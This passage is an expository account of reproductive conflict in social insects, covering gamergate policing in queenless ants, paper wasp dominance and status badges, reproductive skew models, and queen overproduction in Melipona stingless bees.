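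Kinship still matters under enforcement. If workers were unrelated to the queen's offspring, the right-hand side of the inequality for a first laying worker would be zero. She would lose nothing by neglecting the brood, so selection would favor laying as long as any of her eggs survived.

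## Rule by aggression in paper wasps and queenless ants

In colonies of a few dozen insects, a single breeder can hold her position by force because she can reach her rivals. She may fight them, eat their eggs or, in one group of ants, bite off a body part they need for mating. In a honeybee colony, by contrast, the queen attacks nobody, and thousands of workers destroy each other's eggs.

The Japanese ant *Diacamma* cf. *indicum* gives some idea of how large a colony one ant can control by touch and aggression. It is one of about 100 "queenless" ant species, which have lost the queen caste altogether. One mated worker in each colony, the gamergate, lays the eggs that become females. She tours the nest touching the other workers, which respond to the hydrocarbons on her body, but each contact restrains a worker's ovaries for only about three hours. She also attacks workers that are laying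 and destroys their eggs. To touch every worker once in three hours, she would have to touch one every 3.6 minutes in a colony of 50 and one every 54 seconds in a colony of 200, while a honeybee queen would have to touch almost five a second in hers.

Adejumo, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023), in *A real-time feedback system stabilises the regulation of worker reproduction*, filmed 15 colonies of 58 to 214 marked workers for 12 hours each. In colonies of fewer than 100 workers, the gamergate touched more than 80 per cent of them in 20 patrols. In larger colonies she patrolled more but still made far fewer contacts per worker.

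They also simulated how a gamergate could adjust her patrols without knowing the size of her colony. Each simulated worker has a score for how close she is to laying. The score rises slowly, and contact with the gamergate cuts it by about 90 per cent. The gamergate has a score, *I*, which rises when she meets a worker that is close to laying and otherwise fades. She rests for 100*e*<sup>−20*I*</sup> steps between patrols, so a score of 0.1 shortens her rest from 100 steps to about 14. In colonies of 20 to 60 workers, the workers' average score fell from its starting value of 0.25 and stayed below it. It fluctuated in colonies of 80 to 100 workers and rose in colonies of 140 or more.

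The exact threshold means little because the simulated ants walk at random, but real colonies of this species do start producing workers' sons at about 100 workers. That match doesn't prove that the gamergate has lost control, because workers also police each other's eggs less in large colonies. If the gamergate has mated only once, workers may gain by letting each other's sons live when the colony has enough labour to raise them.

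### Fighting for rank on a paper wasp nest

Paper wasps of the genus *Polistes* live in colonies of tens of individuals. One mated female or a small group of them starts a nest in spring. Foundresses that share a nest are usually close relatives (Sheehan and Jernigan 2024, *How does communication evolve*). They fight until they settle into a roughly linear hierarchy, in which the top female (the alpha) dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the alpha, and so on. *Brighter-colored paper wasps (Polistes dominula) have larger poison glands* reports that in southern Spain the alpha lays most of the eggs while her subordinates forage, feed the larvae and collect nest material. The alpha also eats eggs that subordinates lay.

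A subordinate foundress is a more serious rival than a honeybee worker because she has mated and can have daughters as well as sons. If the alpha is her full sister, she helps raise nieces and nephews related to her by 0.375. If the alpha dies, the next in rank may inherit the nest and its workers. A foundress with no relatives on the nest could benefit from helping only through inheritance. The share of breeding that the alpha leaves to the others varies, and biologists have several formal models to explain why.

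In paper wasps and queenless ants, the alpha female mostly enforces her reproductive monopoly herself, but imperfectly. For example, many workers lay eggs in queenright colonies of *Polistes chinensis*.

Fighting harms both sides, so wasps benefit from remembering whom they have already fought. *Seeing life in the teeming world* notes that this is far easier with tens of nestmates than with tens of thousands. Wasps of the North American species *Polistes fuscatus* recognise each other's faces. When Tibbetts changed the facial markings of wild wasps with paint, the altered wasps received more aggression, while wasps that she painted without changing their appearance did not. But populations in central Pennsylvania and southern Louisiana have more uniform faces and showed no sign of individual recognition in experiments.

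### The dispute over badges of status

Wasps cannot use individual recognition to judge strangers. Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, argued that *Polistes dominula* instead uses a badge of status, a mark that reveals how well its bearer fights. The badge consists of black spots on the clypeus, the yellow plate in the middle of the face. The signal is how "broken" the pattern is, which depends on the number of spots and how wavy their edges are. To measure this, Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, reduced each clypeus to a grid 60 pixels wide, counted the black pixels in each column and took the standard deviation across the columns, leaving out the edges. On this measure, a plain yellow face scores zero.

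In Ithaca, New York, larger wasps had more broken facial patterns, and wasps with more broken patterns were more likely to win staged fights. It isn't obvious why weak wasps don't grow the same spots, since a little black pigment presumably takes few resources to make. Tibbetts investigated by painting spots on wasps with model-aeroplane paint, as Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* reported. Wasps painted to look stronger suffered more intense aggression when they lost, but paint that preserved a wasp's natural spots had no such effect. Tibbetts and Dale concluded that social punishment for bluffing keeps the patterns reliable as signals of strength. Later work in North America linked broken patterns to better survival under physiological stress and greater reproductive success in the wild.

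Researchers in Spain repeated some of the American experiments, watched wasps in the field and found no evidence that the spots are a signal. Only about 20 per cent of Spanish foundresses have any black on the clypeus, compared with more than 80 per cent of wasps in the New York and Michigan populations. If Spanish foundresses met at random, neither wasp would have a spot in 64 per cent of encounters. In Italy, where about 40 per cent have spots, most studies also found no signalling. In the exception, foundresses encountered dead wasps whose hydrocarbons had been removed, and they challenged those with the strongest badges least.

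Populations differ partly because their wasps grow up in different conditions. Spanish pupae reared at cooler temperatures developed much blacker and more broken patterns, but these patterns were unrelated to body size or other measures of quality. Across six populations, Tibbetts and colleagues found the least broken patterns in Italy, where the wasps were also smallest. Wasps carrying a parasitic insect also had less broken patterns. But brokenness was unrelated to size in Michigan, one of the places with good evidence for the badge, so any information the pattern carries there must be about something other than size.

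The Spanish and American results can both be right. *P. dominula* was introduced to North America, so either its ancestors came from a European population that used the badge or the badge became useful after they arrived. Sheehan and Jernigan suspect that how often foundresses share nests matters, because a badge is more useful where wasps often have to settle rank. They note that black marks also signal quality in a close relative, *P. gallicus*, which would be consistent with some populations of *P. dominula* having lost the badge. Nobody has yet shown which history is correct.

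### A docile queen

Queens of small colonies are not always aggressive. In the Indian paper wasp *Ropalidia marginata*, the queen is docile and rarely attacks other wasps, yet she is normally the only egg-layer. The workers attack each other, but these attacks seem to regulate foraging. Wasps that are attacked more often forage more, and attacks become more frequent when the colony is hungry.

If the queen disappears, one worker becomes extremely aggressive, then calms down within a few days and becomes the next queen. Neither her age nor her previous rank predicts that she will be the successor. The queen probably keeps her position with a pheromone from her Dufour's gland, since researchers could subdue an aggressive successor by applying the old queen's gland extract to the nest. The successor's aggression may serve mainly to speed up her development into a queen.

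Relatedness does not explain the workers' restraint very well. The queen mates with one to three males, which lowers the average relatedness between her daughters to about 0.5. Workers can also mate, leave to found a nest or take over an existing one, so some of them may be waiting for a better chance to breed.

### Punishing a challenger in *Dinoponera*

Colonies of the Brazilian queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* have about 80 workers. *Pretender punishment induced by chemical signalling in a queenless ant* (Monnin, Ratnieks and colleagues, 2002) describes a near-linear hierarchy of three to five high-ranking workers, with the gamergate at the top. The high-rankers do little work, and one of them, usually the second in rank (the beta), takes over when the gamergate dies. The gamergate keeps them subordinate with ritualised attacks, which *The role of juvenile hormone in regulating reproductive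 physiology and dominance* describes as blocking and boxing with the antennae. The other workers take little part in these contests.

When a high-ranker challenges the gamergate anyway, the two may fight briefly and chase each other around the nest, trampling the brood. During a lull, the gamergate may run up, rub her sting against the challenger without piercing her, and run away. Low-ranking workers often respond by seizing the challenger. Up to six at a time hold her by her appendages, taking turns, for as long as three or four days. She typically loses her rank and any chance of breeding, and occasionally the workers kill her.

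Monnin and colleagues tested whether the smear triggers the attack. They dissected the Dufour's glands of gamergates, betas and low-ranking workers, rubbed the contents onto betas in other colonies, and filmed them for 30 minutes. Workers immobilised betas more often and for longer when the gland came from a gamergate. Betas lost their high rank in 4 of 9 trials with gamergate glands, compared with 2 of 27 with the others. A foreign smell can't explain the difference because every gland came from another colony. The evidence is thin, since there were only nine gamergate glands and the researchers used some betas in several trials.

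The table shows what each party gains or loses if the challenger wins, assuming that the gamergate has mated once, the other ants are her daughters, and each breeder has equal numbers of sons and daughters.

| Ant | Relatedness to the offspring if the gamergate stays | Relatedness to the offspring if the challenger wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gamergate | 0.5 (her own) | 0.25 (her daughter's) |
| Low-ranking worker | 0.5 (her mother's) | 0.375 (her sister's) |
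| Challenger | 0.5 (her mother's) | 0.5 (her own) |

An early challenge lets the challenger act before her sisters do, even though she seems to gain nothing by these figures. If she waits for her mother to die, a high-ranking sister may take over instead, and the challenger would then be related to the colony's offspring by only 0.375.

Low-ranking workers have almost no chance of breeding, so they do best by keeping their mother in place. A takeover also delays reproduction, because the replacement needs about six weeks to mate and fully activate her ovaries. The gamergate identifies the challenger and the low-ranking workers subdue her, so the gamergate avoids a long fight that she might lose.

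A beta that could produce the same chemical might turn the workers against the gamergate. Invading queens of another ant, *Leptothorax gredleri*, do something similar by smearing the resident queen with a secretion that makes her workers attack her. Monnin and colleagues suggest either that only a fully fertile *Dinoponera* can make the signal, or that low-rankers would evolve to ignore it if betas forged it, because low-rankers lose from frequent takeovers. Gamergates' glands contained a higher proportion of long-chain hydrocarbons than low-rankers' glands, with betas in between. This fits the first explanation, but nobody has tested whether a beta could make the signal if selection favoured it.

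### Mutilation in *Diacamma*

In *Diacamma*, the gamergate disables most of her rivals before they can challenge her. Every female emerges from her cocoon with a pair of gemmae, tiny appendages on the thorax that correspond to wings. *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance* describes how the gamergate bites the gemmae off newly emerged ants, which then remain workers for life. The nerve connections to the gemmae's sensory hairs degenerate, and an ant without gemmae never mates. AntWiki lists one known exception among the *Diacamma* species studied and describes this form of control as unique among ants. In *Social mutilation in the Ponerine ant Diacamma*, Ramaswamy, Peeters and colleagues (2004) traced the cues for the biting to the victims.

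Mutilation prevents workers from mating but leaves them able to lay male eggs. Tsuji, Peeters and Hölldobler, in *Experimental investigation of the mechanism of reproductive differentiation in the queenless ant*, report that mutilated workers have inactive ovaries and are not aggressive while the gamergate is present, but can lay once she is gone. The gamergate therefore still has to patrol, even though none of her workers can replace her as a mother of daughters.

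After the gamergate dies, the next female to emerge usually keeps her gemmae, mates and becomes the new gamergate. Cuvillier-Hot, Gadagkar and colleagues (2002), in *Regulation of reproduction in a queenless ant*, found that the future gamergate of *D. ceylonense* is very aggressive towards infertile workers in the first days of adulthood. She stops at about three weeks, when she begins to lay male eggs and is ready to mate. Her hydrocarbons change over the same period, so a chemical signal seems to replace aggression.

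A mutilated worker loses any chance of having daughters, but the other workers may benefit from her loss. If their mother has mated once, they are more closely related to her offspring (0.5) than to a sister's (0.375), as low-ranking *Dinoponera* workers are. They also avoid harmful fights over who will breed. In *Reproductive conflicts affect labor and immune defense in the queenless ant Diacamma*, Bocher, Doums and colleagues (2008) split colonies of a species known as "nilgiri", whose gamergate does not mutilate the others, leaving some groups without a gamergate. Those groups did less work, especially brood care. Fifteen days after the split, their workers were also worse at clearing injected bacteria. Even workers that had stayed out of the conflicts had weaker defenses, which suggests that the cause was stress rather than the attacks themselves.

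### Tournaments in *Harpegnathos*

Colonies of the Indian jumping ant, *Harpegnathos saltator*, start with an ordinary queen. When she dies, the workers duel, and a group of winners gradually become gamergates, which mate, lay eggs and continue to duel. In the related species *H. venator*, researchers removed the queens and injected workers with RNA that blocks the gene for neuroparsin-A, a hormone-like protein. *An evolutionarily conserved pathway mediated by neuroparsin-A regulates reproductive plasticity in ants* reports that after nine days these workers had more yolk-filled egg cells than workers given a control injection, so the protein seems to hold back workers' change into gamergates.

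Becoming a gamergate affects much more than the ovaries. Gamergates' brains are 19 per cent smaller than those of foragers. Their median lifespan is about 1,100 days, compared with 217 days for workers, according to *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants*. An older paper, *Stress Resistance and Longevity Are Not Directly Linked to Levels of Enzymatic Antioxidants*, reported only that lifespan more than doubled. Ensheathing glia, brain cells that protect neurons in fruit flies, decline more slowly with age in gamergates than in workers, according to *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas tracking the neural basis of division of labour*.

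Gamergates can also become workers again. Penick, Ghaninia and colleagues (2021) report in the supplementary material to *Reversible plasticity in brain size, behaviour and physiology* that gamergates matched foragers on every trait measured, including brain volume, six to eight weeks after being forced to stop reproducing. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the researchers isolated these gamergates and left 30 others in their colonies for comparison. The isolated ants stopped laying eggs within days and began to behave like workers within weeks.

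Gamergates that had reverted to workers had a median lifespan of only 188 days, even though they had also once won duels. This is evidence against the idea that duel winners live longer because they were healthier to begin with.

Workers do much of the policing in this species, seizing and holding nestmates whose ovaries are becoming active. They probably recognise these nestmates by chemical changes that come with fertility, and no gamergate has to mark the victim first. Monnin and colleagues argue that the existing gamergates lose less from a new breeder than a *Dinoponera* gamergate would, because a colony has several breeders and an extra one does not overthrow the rest. The workers, however, lose labour with each new breeder, since gamergates work less.

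Workers also police gamergates that researchers place in a colony with established breeders, which is one way to turn the gamergates back into workers. The ordinary workers in those colonies lived for a median of 184 days, about as long as the reverted gamergates and a month less than workers elsewhere, possibly because the harsh policing stresses the whole colony.

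## How several breeders divide reproduction

A jumping ant colony can have a group of gamergates, and colonies of many other ants, bees and wasps also have more than one female who could breed. Biologists call the inequality between these females' shares of the offspring reproductive skew. It is lowest when they all have the same number of offspring and highest when one female has them all.

Researchers often measure skew as the share of offspring produced by the female who has the most, usually called the dominant. With two females, this share ranges from 0.5 to 1. Small samples inflate it because chance alone rarely produces an even split. If two females lay equally often and researchers test ten eggs, there is about a one-in-three chance that one female laid at least seven of them.

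### Concession and restraint

The basic models concern two females who can nest together or apart. A dominant alone produces 1 unit of offspring, a subordinate alone produces *x*, and the pair together produce *k*. The relatedness between the females is *r*, and each counts one of the other's offspring as worth *r* of her own. (For full sisters *r* is 0.75.)

Let *p* be the subordinate's share. If she stays, she has *pk* offspring, and the dominant's (1 − *p*)*k* offspring are worth *r*(1 − *p*)*k* to her. If she leaves, her total is *x* + *r*. She does at least as well by staying if *p* is no less than

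[*x* − *r*(*k* − 1)] / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

The concession model, which Reeve and Ratnieks published in 1993, assumes that the dominant decides who lays. The dominant benefits from having a helper, so she lets the subordinate have the smallest share of reproduction that will keep her from leaving, and takes the rest herself.

Johnstone and Cant (1999), in *Reproductive skew and the threat of eviction*, argued that subordinates can often lay without the dominant's permission. In their restraint model, the subordinate controls her own laying but the dominant can throw her out. The dominant's total is (1 − *p*)*k* + *rpk* if she tolerates the subordinate and 1 + *rx* if she evicts her. The most that the subordinate can take is therefore

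[*k* − 1 − *rx*] / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

The table gives both shares for *k* = 1.8 and *x* = 0.6.

| Relatedness | Subordinate's share under concession | Subordinate's share under restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.78 |

A subordinate who helps a close relative already gains from the relative's offspring, so she will stay for a smaller share of the reproduction. A dominant loses less when a close relative lays eggs, so she will tolerate the subordinate taking a larger share. In this example, a full sister would stay without laying any eggs.

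In both models the pair should stay together only if *k* is greater than 1 + *x*. Here *k* is 1.8 and 1 + *x* is 1.6. This condition does not depend on relatedness, so even unrelated females should cooperate if they divide the offspring suitably.

Buston, Reeve and colleagues (2007), in *Reproductive skew and the evolution of group dissolution tactics*, argued that the two models are the same. Whichever female controls the split gives the other just enough to keep the group together, and her own share rises with relatedness. In the example, raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 increases the controlling female's share by 0.11 in both models. The predictions look opposite only because biologists usually describe them in terms of the subordinate's share.

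Buston and colleagues also questioned the threats that the models assume. If eviction attempts do not reduce reproduction, a female who would produce more alone on the nest than elsewhere should try to evict her partner, whatever their relatedness and however poor her chances. Suppose whichever female keeps the nest produces 1 and the other 0.6. An unrelated subordinate then needs a 0.33 share of the reproduction if she is certain to lose the contest, about 0.36 if she has a one in ten chance of winning, and 0.56 if she is certain to win.

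### The tug-of-war

Reeve, Emlen and Keller (1998), in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies*, modelled a pair in which neither female controls the split. Each spends some of the nest's resources on competing for a larger share, and whatever they spend is lost to the brood. If the dominant spends a fraction *u* and the subordinate a fraction *v*, the pair produce *k*(1 − *u* − *v*), of which the dominant gets

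*u* / (*u* + *bv*)

Here *b* measures how effectively the subordinate competes, with *b* = 1 if she is as strong as the dominant. The solution is the pair of values at which neither female gains by changing her own effort.

For equally strong females, that comes to (1 − *r*)/4 each. Unrelated females waste half of what they could have produced, and females related by 0.5 waste a quarter. In both cases, each female gets half of the remaining offspring. Relatedness has little effect on the split even when one female is stronger. Its effect is greatest at *b* = 0.12, where the dominant's share rises from about 0.74 for unrelated females to 0.89 for genetically identical ones. What the subordinate could produce alone has no direct effect on the split.

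She can still leave, however, and would often do better to leave. With *k* = 1.8, two equally strong unrelated females would produce 0.9 between them, compared with 1.6 if they separated. Nonacs (2019), in *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding*, found the same difficulty in a later model that combines concessions with a tug-of-war. At its solutions, groups often produce less than their members would separately.

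### Tests in paper wasps

Paper wasps suit these models because their groups are small and any foundress could breed alone. The concession model predicts higher skew in more closely related groups. For wasps and bees with similarly simple societies, *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models* (Green, Cant and Field, 2014) cites three studies that found this pattern and seven that found no link between relatedness and skew.

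One reason for the weak results may be that skew hardly varies. In *High reproductive skew in tropical hover wasps*, Sumner, Casiraghi and colleagues studied 13 nests that differed considerably in the conditions expected to affect skew. On 11 of them, a single female had laid all the female eggs.

Green and colleagues looked for larger differences in relatedness and strength. The parasitic wasp *Polistes semenowi* takes over nests of *P. dominula* and uses the resident females to rear its own young. A parasite is unrelated to her subordinates, whereas the dominant in an ordinary nest typically had a relatedness of 0.70 to hers, so the concession model predicts lower skew on parasitised nests. The parasite is also usually larger, with thicker mandibles, so the tug-of-war model predicts higher skew.

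The researchers matched 30 parasitised nests in southern Spain with 30 ordinary ones, removed ten eggs from each to stimulate laying, and collected the nests a week later. Genetic markers showed that dominants had laid 96 per cent of the female eggs on parasitised nests and 90 per cent on the others. This is weak evidence for the tug-of-war, because the difference was significant with all the nests included (p = 0.04) but not when the researchers left out one ordinary nest with unusually low skew (p = 0.08).

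The season may also have made concessions hard to detect. An unrelated subordinate needs a share of *x*/*k* to stay, which is close to zero if she has little chance of starting her own nest. These nests were about to produce their first workers, so it may already have been too late for her to leave.

Dissections gave a second reason to suspect competition. About three-quarters of the subordinates had at least one well-formed egg in their ovaries, but very few had offspring. If the females had settled on a division of reproduction, most subordinates would not need these eggs. They may have been trying to lay and losing their eggs to the dominant, or they may have been keeping their ovaries ready in case she died.

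### Unrelated helpers and nest inheritance

The concession model has most difficulty explaining why some paper wasps help unrelated dominants and have hardly any offspring themselves. Full sisters can benefit from staying together however they divide reproduction, but an unrelated subordinate gains nothing from the dominant's offspring and should demand a substantial share of reproduction. *The rise and fall of transactional skew theory* (Nonacs 2006) describes a study of *P. dominula* in which every pair had high skew, related or not. Nonacs and his colleagues also examined ten other populations of *Polistes* and one of a hover wasp, and found that pairs with little or no relatedness almost never fitted any version of the theory.

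These tests count only the offspring that a subordinate has while the dominant is alive, and leave out her chance of inheriting the nest. In the worked example, an unrelated subordinate needs 0.6 units of offspring to make staying worthwhile. A one-in-three chance of inheriting a nest that still produces 1.8 units would give her the same, even if she laid no eggs before then.

Inheritance also affects how hard subordinates work. Foraging is dangerous, and a wasp who expects to inherit has more to lose by dying. As expected, Field and Cant (2006), in *Helping effort in primitively eusocial wasps*, report that helpers nearer the front of the queue work less in *P. dominula* and the hover wasp *Liostenogaster flavolineata*. Even with a chance of inheriting, subordinates may have lower fitness than they would have had nesting alone, according to a growing body of work that Nonacs cited in 2019.

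### Why the models are hard to tell apart

*Social and genetic structure of paper wasp cofoundress associations* reports that, in 24 groups of *Polistes bellicosus* foundresses, relatedness either did not predict skew or was associated with lower skew. The dominant's size relative to the subordinate's did not predict skew either. The researchers took this as evidence against the concession model. Reeve and Keller later argued that the same results fitted a tug-of-war model, or a version of the concession model for places where nest sites are full.

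Researchers cannot measure how many offspring a subordinate wasp would have produced if she had left, so they have to use a population average, which may be far from what that wasp could expect. Wasps may also be unable to tell how closely related they are to each nestmate. If dominants make concessions according to average relatedness, skew will not vary with relatedness from nest to nest, even if the concession model is right.

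In the early 1990s, Reeve and Nonacs removed eggs from nests of *P. fuscatus*, and subordinates became more aggressive. Researchers later cited this result as support for concessions. Nonacs and his colleagues repeated the experiment with video cameras and found that handling the nest had made the wasps more active. Active wasps meet more often and so attack each other more often. Once the researchers allowed for what each wasp was doing, removing eggs had no significant effect on aggression. Nonacs concluded that his earlier results were suspect. But *Subordinate wasps are more aggressive in colonies with low reproductive skew* reports a link between aggression and skew after allowing for activity, and concludes that no current model is convincing.

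Nonacs proposed that wasps follow a simpler convention, such as joining a sister and letting her lay all the eggs but nesting alone if the other wasp is unrelated. He compared a wasp that follows this convention with one that also joins unrelated females and negotiates a share of the eggs. When both recognised kin correctly 95 per cent of the time, the negotiator always did better, but never by more than 3 per cent. Such a small gain might not be worth the effort of keeping track of everyone's offspring. The convention does not explain unrelated helpers well, though, because a wasp that follows it would join an unrelated female only by mistake.

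The evidence for concessions is better in some other insects. Andrade, Miranda and colleagues (2016) report in *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* that dominant females of the orchid bee *Euglossa melanotricha* leave some reproduction to both related and unrelated subordinates. *Intracolonial genetic variation affects reproductive skew and colony productivity during colony foundation* found higher skew in pairs of founding females of the termite *Reticulitermes speratus* when the females were more closely related.

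The evidence from ants is harder to interpret. In some species, several unrelated queens found a nest together and share reproduction about equally. Reeve and colleagues counted this as evidence for the concessions model, which predicts that unrelated females receive the largest shares. But their tug-of-war model also predicts equal shares for unrelated females if they are equally strong. In a second version of that model, competitors are equally efficient but control different amounts of food, and the shares are equal as long as the poorer queen controls at least a quarter of the food.

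### When workers choose the breeders

These models leave out workers, but in some larger colonies workers decide which females breed. The wasp *Parachartergus colobopterus* of Central and South America founds new colonies in swarms of many workers and several queens. The colony replaces its queens only after all but one or two have died. Queens and workers have the same body form, so many young females can compete to become queens. When too many try, workers attack the candidates, which keeps their ovaries from developing. The established queens seldom interact with workers except to ask for food.

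This cycle keeps relatedness higher than the number of queens would suggest, because if only one queen is left, all the new queens are her daughters. Suppose she mated once and five of her daughters now breed, each also mated once. A worker is then related by 0.75 to the fifth of her nestmates that share her mother and by 0.1875 to the rest, who are her cousins. The average is 0.30, compared with 0.15 if the five queens were unrelated. On average, she is also more closely related to the queens' sons (0.20) than to other workers' sons (0.15), so relatedness favours worker policing even though each queen has mated only once.

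Worker control is more violent in the red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*. Some colonies have one queen and others have several. *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant* (Guo, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes the ants in multi-queen colonies as less aggressive. Workers in these colonies still kill some of the queens.

Which queens fire ant workers kill depends on a supergene, a block of several hundred genes inherited together, which has two variants, SB and Sb. Queens in single-queen colonies have two copies of SB, while laying queens in multi-queen colonies have one copy of each. Keller and Ross reported in 1998 that workers in multi-queen colonies kill queens without Sb when those queens begin to lay. Their study used a marker gene that was later found to lie within the supergene. Workers that carry Sb do most of the killing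 and seem to recognise their victims by smell. Queens with two copies of Sb tend to die young without being attacked.

Biologists call a gene that makes its bearers recognise and favour other bearers a "green beard". Sb behaves like one, and its advantage does not depend on kinship across the rest of the genome. A queen with one copy of each variant who mates with an SB male passes Sb to half of her daughters. Workers that inherited it may therefore kill full sisters that did not, if those sisters start laying in the nest.

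## Who decides which larvae become queens

Fire ant workers kill adult queens, after the colony has already used food and labor to raise them. Honeybee workers determine much earlier which females will breed, through what they feed each larva.

Stingless bees found new colonies by swarming, as honeybees do, so adult workers in both groups have little use for more than a few new queens. But a larva that becomes a queen might inherit a colony, while the whole colony shares the loss of one worker. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2004), in *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees*, call this a tragedy of the commons because each larva gains by taking from a shared resource, the workforce, but all of them lose if many do so.

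### Queen cells and food in honeybees

A honeybee queen is about twice the size of a worker. Workers raise queens in a few larger cells that hang down from the comb, and feed the larvae in them royal jelly, a secretion from the nurses' glands. They give larvae in ordinary cells too little food to become queens. *Workers Make the Queens in Melipona Bees* (Jarau, van Veen and colleagues, 2010) explains that diet changes a larva's levels of juvenile hormone and of the hormones that control moulting, and that these steer her development. A larva can become either a queen or a worker for roughly her first three days, so a colony that suddenly loses its queen can still raise a new one from a larva in an ordinary cell.

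A honeybee larva in a worker cell can do little to avoid becoming a worker. Nurses feed her bit by bit through the open top of the cell, so they could kill her if she started to develop as a queen. Wenseleers and colleagues point out that even if she succeeded, she would be the size of a worker and would almost certainly lay too few eggs to sustain a colony of 35,000 bees. Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that about half of female honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose, compared with the 1 in 10,000 that do.

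Because workers control the food, they could also favour their full sisters when raising queens, but the University of Sussex's lecture notes describe such favouritism as weak or absent. Even a worker that could recognise her full sisters would have limited influence, because many nurses feed the same larva and, in a colony with ten fathers, about nine in ten of those nurses have a different father from hers.

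If one male fathers more than his share of a colony's new queens, his worker daughters may be favouring their full sisters, or his larvae may be better at getting food from every nurse. Counting each male's queen daughters cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers would need to know which nurses fed which queen larvae.

Honeybee workers raise a few more queens than they need, as insurance. When the mother queen leaves with a swarm, several daughter queens are still developing in the old nest. According to *Self Assessment in Insects*, the first to emerge kills her rivals in their cells, and if several emerge together they grapple and sting each other until only one is left. Most of these rivals are half-sisters, whose offspring would carry far fewer of the winner's genes than her own would. The colony loses little from these deaths because so few queens are killed.

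### Why *Melipona* larvae can choose

Workers have much less control in *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees from the American tropics. They fill a cell with all the food a larva will need, the queen lays an egg on top, and the workers seal the cell. All the cells are the same size and queens are no larger than workers, so a female larva has enough food to become either.

To see how many should become queens, suppose that *Q* of a colony's female larvae are becoming queens and *W* are becoming workers. One more larva now switches from worker to queen. She gains about a 1/*Q* chance of inheriting the next swarm, at the expense of her sisters. Her own success counts 1 to her and a sister's counts *R*<sub>f</sub>, so her gain is (1 − *R*<sub>f</sub>)/*Q*. (For full sisters these values are 1 and 0.75, which is the same comparison as 0.5 and 0.375 for their offspring.) The colony loses 1/*W*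 of its workforce. If its output of swarms and males falls by the same fraction, the larva loses (*R*<sub>f</sub> + *R*<sub>m</sub>)/*W*, where *R*<sub>m</sub> is her relatedness to the colony's males. Gain and loss are equal when the share of females becoming queens, *Q*/(*Q* + *W*), is

(1 − *R*<sub>f</sub>)/(1 + *R*<sub>m</sub>)

*R*<sub>m</sub> depends on who lays the male eggs. A brother counts 0.25 where queens produce all the males, but where workers do, the usual halving for males no longer applies and a full sister's son counts the full 0.75. If workers produce a share *ψ* of the males, the general formula, which starts from the unhalved values of 0.5 and 0.75, is

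*R*<sub>m</sub> = [0.5(1 − *ψ*) + 0.75*ψ*]/(2 − *ψ*)

*Melipona* queens normally mate once, so *R*<sub>f</sub> is 0.75. The model therefore predicts that 20 per cent of females (0.25/1.25) will become queens if the mother queen produces the males, and about 14 per cent (0.25/1.75) if workers do. The share is lower when workers produce the males because the larva is more closely related to those males, so it loses more when colony output falls. For honeybees, with *R*<sub>f</sub> at 0.3 and *R*<sub>m</sub> at 0.25, the same formula gives 56 per cent.

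### Predicted and measured shares

Wenseleers and Ratnieks gathered data on four *Melipona* species. In *M. favosa*, where workers produce nearly all the males, 5.1 per cent of females became queens, compared with 15.8 per cent in *M. beecheii*, where the queen produces them. The other two species, in which queens and workers both produce males, fell in between. This order fits the theory, but four species would fall into it by chance one time in 24. All four produced fewer queens than the formula predicts.

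Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, traced this shortfall to the assumption that losing a tenth of the new workers reduces a colony's output by a tenth. In their model, a colony splits in two when it reaches a certain size, so its output of swarms depends on how fast its workforce grows. With their average figures, a colony without surplus queens adds about 4.5 workers a day for every 100 it has and loses 2.45, so its workforce grows by about 2.1 per cent a day. If a tenth of females become queens, the colony adds only 4.1 workers per 100, and growth falls to 1.6 per cent. Losing a tenth of the new workers therefore cuts the output of swarms by more than a fifth. Growth stops when about 45 per cent of females become queens.

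The revised prediction is roughly

0.46 × (1 − *R*<sub>f</sub>)/(1 + 0.39*R*<sub>m</sub>)

where 0.46 is the fraction of new workers left over after replacing those that die. The loss of males has less weight than in the old formula because the workers that founded the colony can go on rearing males until they die.

| *Melipona* species | Males that are workers' sons | Females becoming queens: old prediction | Females becoming queens: revised prediction | Females becoming queens: observed |
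|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M. beecheii* | 1% | 20.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| *M. asilvai* | 20% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| *M. scutellaris* | 23% | 19.0% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| *M. subnitida* | 36% | 18.4% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| *M. bicolor* | 38% | 18.3% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| *M. marginata* | 38% | 18.3% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| *M. quadrifasciata* | 64% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| *M. favosa* | 95% | 14.7% | 7.6% | 7.8% |

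The revised model predicts an average of 10.0 per cent, close to the observed averages of 8.4 per cent in these eight species and 9.7 per cent in a larger set of 21. But its margin of error runs from 4.9 to 13.5 per cent, and Ferreira and colleagues knew the figure they were trying to explain, though they took the inputs from separate data on worker deaths and cell-building.

The effect of kinship looks weaker than it did in 2004. *M. beecheii* still has the highest share of queens, but the other seven species show no clear trend. *M. favosa*, in which almost all males are workers' sons, even produces slightly more queens than *M. asilvai*, in which a fifth are. Ferreira and colleagues consider their estimates too uncertain for comparisons between single species. Their model also predicts only a modest trend, partly because queens lay a higher proportion of female eggs in species where workers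 lay more male eggs.

In 22 species outside *Melipona*, all stingless bees except the honeybee, an average of 0.07 per cent of females become queens, less than a hundredth of the *Melipona* share. The difference counts against the idea that *Melipona* colonies keep spare queens in case they lose their own, since the other species face the same risk.

### Why killing the surplus does not stop it

According to the Royal Society (2022), up to 20 per cent of the *Melipona* bees emerging at a given moment can be queens, and workers kill most of them. Workers may also drive queens out of the nest or imprison them in wax-and-resin cells or empty food pots, where a few remain available to replace the colony's queen if she dies (*Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)*).

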